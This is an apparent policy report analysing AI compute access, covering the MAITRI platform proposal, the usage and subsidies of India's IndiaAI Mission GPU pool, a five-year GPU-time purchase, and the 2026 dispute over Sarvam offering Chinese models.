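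The 5% probably began as a share of people. Tsado and Lee studied 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network for AI talent, and found that 1% had GPUs at work and another 4% could pay for them in the cloud. The rest used ordinary laptops or Google's free service. A year later Tsado and Miller wrote that 5% of Africa's AI innovators had reliable access to advanced compute. Separately, they wrote that unmet demand for training would reach 7 million GPU-hours over three years. Gitau seems to have taken 5% of those hours. But 5% of people can use far more or far less than 5% of the compute, and unmet demand already excludes the compute people have.

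Gitau's method is still better than a general request for GPUs, because it gives donors and governments a figure they can check. Gitau also paired the demand index with a second index of whether countries have the electricity, skilled people and institutions to use the compute. Nigeria ranks first on demand because of its 110 million internet users and strong online commerce, but it scores poorly on readiness. Gitau had seen the same problem at the African Development Bank, which bought computers that nobody had switched on after three years.

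### Use and control

Martin Tisné feared the same outcome on a larger scale, with countries building data centres that would go unused a few years later. He wanted more effort on local-language data, and on the volunteers who maintain small pieces of open-source software that larger projects rely on. Tsado and Miller confirm that many African data-centre operators have underused racks, but they also blame the price of GPUs. In some markets, a single high-end chip costs close to an average person's annual income. On their account, some data centres are underused because the people who want compute can't afford it, and a subsidy would help.

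Garg hoped that small models for particular fields would reduce the need for compute, and repeated the technology executive Vishal Sikka's comparison between AI companies, which talk in gigawatts, and a person, who runs on 2,000 calories a day, about the power of a 100-watt bulb. The arithmetic is right, but one gigawatt equals the power of 10 million such people, and a large data centre may serve at least that many users. The better argument for small models is that they run on cheap hardware. LeCun expects a new kind of AI that learns how the physical world works. He thought it might need less compute to train but more to run, so the shortage would shift from training to use.

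Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, objected to the idea of "diffusion". Dhar said technology executives at the summit were using the word to suggest that concentrated computing power would somehow benefit everybody, much like trickle-down economics. The Charter also has "diffusion" in its title, but its stated aim of wider access to the resources themselves is closer to what Dhar wanted. Dhar also doubted that a poor country with an extra gigawatt of electricity should use it for AI.

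Dhar proposed new organisations to connect governments, funders and local developers, and gave Kalpa Impact as an example. Kalpa Impact's working report, *Opening Up Computational Resources for New AI Futures*, drew on research that had supported the working group. Garg launched it at the session, and Kalpa Impact invited comments until 31 March. Devdiscourse's *India AI Summit Launches Report to Democratise Compute for Global South* (2026) summarises the plan that came out of the launch: public and philanthropic money to reduce early risk, shared regional compute, compatible rules and cooperation between developing countries. The plan is similar to MAITRI and leaves the same questions about payment and allocation unanswered.

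Civil society groups also objected that people can gain access to AI without gaining any power over it. Global Solutions Initiative (2024) distinguishes between democratizing AI's use, development, profits and governance, and argues that wider access won't necessarily benefit society without democratic governance. MAITRI mainly addresses use and development. Garg's promise of agency suggests a role in governance too, but a researcher could receive free GPU-hours through the platform without having any say in how later GPU-hours are allocated.

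In January, the AI Now Institute (2026) criticised the summit for opaque organisation and "box-checking" consultation, though it also saw a chance to challenge the usual terms of the debate. The Centre for Communication Governance was more positive about the Declaration's focus on AI resources, but wanted civil society to set the agenda for the lead-up to the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The working group's consultations address part of this criticism, but to address the rest, MAITRI would have to give the people who use its compute and the communities whose data it lists a vote on the rules.

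## After the summit: unused GPUs and the dispute over Sarvam, March to December 2026

A web search in early December 2026 found no launch of MAITRI, no funding, host organisation or participating country for the platform, and no government that had put the Charter into practice. This is weak evidence, because search engines can miss recent or minor announcements, and officials may be preparing the platform without saying so. But a well-funded launch would probably have attracted some coverage in nine and a half months.

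MAITRI also has a rival from the same summit, the International Network of AI for Science Institutions. In the New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments took note of the network, whose purpose is to "pool AI research capabilities across regions". Garg wanted MAITRI to serve research too, but MAITRI is not in the Declaration.

India's own compute pool, then in its second year, is the best available test of the group's ideas, because there is no international platform to judge.

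### How much of the pool is in use

In July 2026 Vaishnaw told parliament that the IndiaAI Mission had granted 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours to 237 projects, as ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission*. A pool of 38,000 GPUs running constantly would supply that many hours in about ten days.

This figure can't include all the grants to foundation-model builders, because Sarvam's grant alone came to about 17.7 million hours, nearly twice the total for all 237 projects.

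The subsidies give a better idea of the model builders' share. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* cites an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to 8 October. The government had committed ₹1,275 crore, of which ₹1,058 crore (83%) was for 16 approvals to model builders. If the state paid the whole bill at Sarvam's likely rate of ₹139 per GPU-hour, that money would buy 76 million GPU-hours, enough to run the full pool for 83 days. If the state paid only 40%, the money would support 190 million GPU-hours, or 209 days.

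The portal had been open for about 580 days by then, so model builders would account for between a seventh and just over a third of its capacity. The range is rough because the pool was smaller in 2025 and some grants probably run past October. The ten-day figure greatly understates use, but even at the higher estimate, most of the pool would be idle.

Direct counts also show that most of the GPUs were unused. In February 2026 the Takshashila Institution put the number in use at 15,114 out of around 40,000, with just over 300 users. The website veda.ng gives lower figures from The Economic Times, which cited an IndiaAI letter to providers: 33,099 GPUs committed, 12,638 assigned to users and 7,418 running. Takshashila's number is closer to the assigned figure, so it may be a count of assigned GPUs on a different date. If the letter is right, users were leaving about two-fifths of the GPUs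 assigned to them idle, which slow approvals can't explain.

### Idle GPUs and waiting startups

A senior official told Business Standard in October, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." Two weeks later, the newspaper's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described startups that could not get GPUs. Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, expected to wait three to six months. Gokul N A, the founder of the robotics company CynLr, said a whole team could wait three or four months for one GPU card.

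Both accounts can be true because they concern different markets. CynLr was waiting for hardware to arrive, but the government's pool only rents out time in data centres. Juspay is an established company that may be too large to qualify for the pool. Many younger startups do qualify but have less need of it. Rahul Agarwalla of SenseAI Ventures, which invests in them, said early-stage startups get enough free cloud credits that the cost of compute isn't a problem in their first year. Founders with those credits have little reason to write a proposal for the pool's GPUs, which cost ₹69 an hour.

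Late delivery was a good explanation in 2025. The last public count of installed GPUs seems to be from June of that year, at about 17,300, and Outlook Business reported warnings of a "supply crunch" when only half the promised GPUs were working. If providers had installed no more by February 2026, Takshashila's figure of 15,114 would have been 87% of the working GPUs. But by October, providers were asking for permission to sell GPU time abroad, which they would be unlikely to do without spare chips.

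Some users blame the types of chip. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Akshita Singh in an interview for *India's AI compute race* (2026) that a major portion of the GPUs suited inference (running a finished model) better than training a large one. That is hard to reconcile with the first tender, in which 77% of the GPUs were H100s or the newer H200s, both good training chips. Later tenders may have brought in more of the smaller chips.

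Abhijeet Kate of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions told Singh that more than 60% of startups requesting access wanted GPUs for inference, though training still used about 80% of GPU-hours. A startup that runs a chatbot needs a few GPUs around the clock at a predictable price, because it often promises its own customers a fixed price for a long period. Kate complained of short contracts and a seven-day cap on leases, which is risky even for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. The cap can't apply to everyone, since Sarvam's grant lasted about six months.

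Subbarao also wanted guarantees of reliable service, citing past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, an older government AI supercomputer. For a company with paying customers, unexpected failures may cost more than a cheaper GPU saves.

The entry rules and the monthly committee make these problems worse, particularly for researchers. According to ThePrint's analysis, researchers, students and fellows received 0.8% of the subsidy, about ₹10 crore, and some received only ₹18 each. Government departments and state-owned companies received 12.5%. That leaves less than 4% for everyone else, including startups that adapt existing models.

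Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India argued that India should give its subsidised GPUs to "a few deserving players", because scale brings disproportionate gains in frontier models, the most advanced ones. That would be a good reason to favour Sarvam over a student if they were competing for the same GPU, but so many GPUs are idle that the government could serve both. Subbarao's suggestion of a small, easy-to-get allocation for researchers in language technology and safety would cost very little.

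The most likely explanation for the idle GPUs is that the government built the pool around large training projects, which few Indian organisations undertake, and its terms don't suit the many smaller companies that want to run models continuously. If so, adding GPUs will not help much unless the terms change too.

### Buying five years of GPU time

The government has changed the terms, mainly for the providers. Until now, providers have bought the GPUs and earned money through the portal only when an approved user ran something. Under the latest tender, the government will buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs and pass it on to startups, researchers and others as they apply, a second official told Business Standard. That is fewer than the 25,000 GPUs MeitY was looking to add in February, according to the Takshashila Institution.

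Five years on 10,000 GPUs is 438 million GPU-hours. If the government bought every hour at the average L1 rate of ₹115, it would pay about ₹5,000 crore, which is nearly half the Mission's budget and more than its allocation for compute. The cost depends heavily on the chip. At the official's two example rates, it would be about ₹2,500 crore for Intel's Gaudi 2 (₹57 an hour) and ₹7,400 crore for AMD's MI300X (₹168 an hour).

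The table shows what happens to one GPU over a year at ₹115 an hour if users keep paying 60% of the price. Officials have not confirmed that share for the new round.

| Share of hours used | Provider earns, old terms | State pays, old terms | Provider earns, new terms | State pays after users' fees, new terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | ₹10.1 lakh | ₹4.0 lakh | ₹10.1 lakh | ₹4.0 lakh |
| 50% | ₹5.0 lakh | ₹2.0 lakh | ₹10.1 lakh | ₹7.1 lakh |
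| 20% | ₹2.0 lakh | ₹0.8 lakh | ₹10.1 lakh | ₹8.9 lakh |

The new terms shift the cost of low GPU use from private companies to taxpayers. If a GPU is always busy, the state pays nothing extra. If it is busy a fifth of the time, the state pays about 11 times as much as before and the provider loses nothing.

There are good reasons to accept some of this risk. Providers with a guaranteed income can raise money more easily, which is the official's main argument. They may also bid lower prices. Model builders could get the multi-year commitments Subbarao asked for. Officials would also have a strong reason to speed up approvals, because every idle hour would cost the government money.

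The main danger is that the government will have to keep paying a fixed price for ageing chips. It would also take on a large fixed cost in a programme that has so far spent little. According to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the government cut the Mission's budget for 2025–26 from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. One year of the new GPUs at ₹115 an hour would use up all of that ₹1,000 crore.

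The government may have committed, but not yet paid, most of the compute subsidy reported as spent. In early February 2026, Takshashila described more than ₹1,100 crore of the subsidy as already disbursed, over 85% of it for Indian models. But according to a reply to parliament cited by veda.ng, IndiaAI had received only ₹400.94 crore in cash for all purposes by 9 February. Under the old terms, unused commitments cost the government little, but under the new ones it would owe the money whether or not anyone used the GPUs.

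The government is also likely to encourage providers to sell GPU time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. The companies asked for this so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grows. Officials said the L1 rates were much lower than prices elsewhere, so a provider with a choice would rather serve a foreign customer than an Indian researcher. The five-year purchase protects Indian users' access to the new GPUs, because the state will already own the hours. Access to the older GPUs has no such protection, but this matters little while so many are idle.

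MAITRI was supposed to help countries find spare GPU time. Under the current plan, a researcher in Nairobi could rent an idle Indian GPU, but at the full commercial price.

### Compute or data

Nishant Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026) that the Mission should spend its next rupee on data. Sahdev applies a standard test for subsidies by asking whether the thing would happen without public money. Large companies are already competing to make compute cheaper, and a GPU that India buys today will be outdated within a few years. Sahdev concludes that a compute subsidy mostly gets India cheaper compute sooner than it would otherwise have it.

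Sahdev argues that data in Indian languages is getting scarcer for three reasons. Machine-written text is filling the web, and models that learn from it tend to lose rare words and regional usage. Elderly speakers are dying before anyone has recorded what they know. Stricter privacy laws make it more expensive to collect new material. No one can record a language after its last fluent speaker has died, whereas a government that puts off buying GPUs can buy better ones later.

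Sahdev wants the state to pay people to record languages that have little written text, with their consent, and to digitize court records, farming advice, university theses and All India Radio's tapes. Sahdev also wants the state to settle who owns the data that people create when they use public services such as Bhashini. Subbarao agreed on the priority, saying "50,000 H100s will not save you" without enough text in Indian languages.

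The best reply is that falling prices don't guarantee access. Indian companies with money were waiting months for GPUs in October, and Gokul N A said the price of industrial-grade chips could double or triple. Leading models have also needed more and more computation, so cheaper chips don't necessarily make them cheaper to train. A country that waits for prices to fall may end up years behind, with excellent recordings but no experience of training models on them. Sahdev accepts part of this, agreeing that researchers need machines and that a startup can't begin without a GPU.

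Sahdev's argument is convincing as a claim about where the next rupee should go, which is how Sahdev puts it, because India already has more subsidised GPUs than people are using. It fails as a case against subsidising compute at all. AIKosh's five-year budget of ₹199.55 crore is about 4% of what the new GPU time would cost at ₹115 an hour, so the government could double spending on datasets by buying time on 9,600 GPUs instead of 10,000. It is less clear that the government could spend the money well, because recording hundreds of languages takes trained fieldworkers and years of work.

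### Sarvam and the Chinese models

The largest argument about the Mission in 2026 was over what companies owe the public after receiving the Mission's support. On 17 November, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that sells access through a single API to AI models running on GPUs in India. Customers pay by the token, a small piece of text. They can choose Sarvam's own model or open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Sarvam said it was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model.

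On the day of the launch, Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan told the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence" and could become a digital colony, as it had once exported cotton and imported cloth. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported the speech and the launch together. Critics online asked why a company that had built its models with public compute was now selling Chinese ones.

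Raghavan replied that private money had paid for all the chips behind Token Factory. The other co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, said that selling tokens brings in revenue to build Indian models. On 25 November the government also denied that Sarvam had misused the Mission's support, as Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reported. The government said that the support was for developing Indian models and that the company's commercial services were separate.

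If the company's account of its chips is accurate, the charge of misuse is wrong, because Sarvam received compute to build models and built them. The wider complaint is harder to dismiss, because public compute helped Sarvam become able to raise private money for other things. But a rule that firms with public support may sell only Indian models would reduce their income and deny their customers good models. In February, Garg had said that the biggest barrier to wider access was a lack of open models and the skills to use them. Token Factory lets Indian developers use strong open models without renting their own GPUs.

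It also partly addresses Raghavan's own warning. When an Indian company runs a Chinese model on Indian servers, its data can stay in the country, and the Chinese developer can't withdraw the weights that Sarvam has already downloaded. But India still depends on Chinese companies for the next version.

But keeping data in India doesn't make it safe. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that criminals now sell prompts and answers taken from inference providers for around $1,000 per terabyte. Some of this data includes access tokens that work like passwords and details of banks' internal networks. They say India has no mature security standard for these providers. They consider the questions about Sarvam legitimate but think the more serious failure is a policy that supports a few chosen companies and neglects the many others an AI industry needs, including security firms.

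### What the state gets back

The government was also planning to own part of Sarvam. In June 2026, Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, citing The Economic Times, reported that Sarvam had given the government compulsorily convertible debentures, debt that must later turn into shares, in return for subsidised compute. The government expected to receive 1–2% of the company during a $300 million funding round that valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion. It is unclear whether the debentures have been converted.

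A stake of that size would be worth $15 million to $30 million. At that valuation, Sarvam's reported subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, about $10.5 million, would buy 0.7% of the company, while its full compute bill of ₹246.71 crore would buy 1.7%. The planned stake therefore fits better with reports that the state pays model builders' whole compute bill, unless the debentures convert at a discount.

Taxpayers would share in Sarvam's success, which is fair, but a 1–2% stake would give the state almost no control. The stake would also make the government a less independent judge of disputes like the one over Token Factory, since it would profit from the service. The companies own the models. In August, the junior electronics minister Jitin Prasada told parliament that the applicants behind the 20 selected proposals would keep their intellectual property, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous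 AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

### Indian models in critical sectors

Eight days before Token Factory opened, officials described a plan that would give the supported companies more customers. The government is likely to push state-run sectors such as defence and aerospace to use Indian models, and may ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). As an official described it, the restriction would depend on who developed a model, so a department might have to avoid DeepSeek even when it runs on Sarvam's servers in India.

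The security case for this is reasonable in defence, where a foreign company could cut off access or see sensitive requests. More government use would also occupy some of the idle GPUs. But there are still few models to choose from. Besides Sarvam's and BharatGen's, the released ones include a video generator called Varya, Soket's EKA-1 and two small models from ZenteiQ. Several other companies, including Gnani and Tech Mahindra, expect to need another 12 to 15 months.

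One official said that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the "capacity" of leading frontier models, but named no model or test, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If a frontier model answered 95% of the questions on a test correctly and an Indian model answered 76%, the Indian model would have 80% of the frontier model's score but make nearly five times as many mistakes. The same Indian model might solve almost nothing on a harder test, or outscore the frontier model on a test of spoken Tamil. "Up to" also suggests that 80% was the best result, and the typical one could be much lower.

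Other evidence suggests a wider gap on difficult work. The Takshashila Institution wrote in February that the best reasoning models still came from American and Chinese laboratories. Sarvam plans a trillion-parameter model, nearly ten times the size of its current largest, for coding, cybersecurity and other work that it says small models can't do. A defence ministry also needs coding and cybersecurity help, so it should test Indian models on those tasks before it gives up foreign ones. It should publish as much of the results as security allows.
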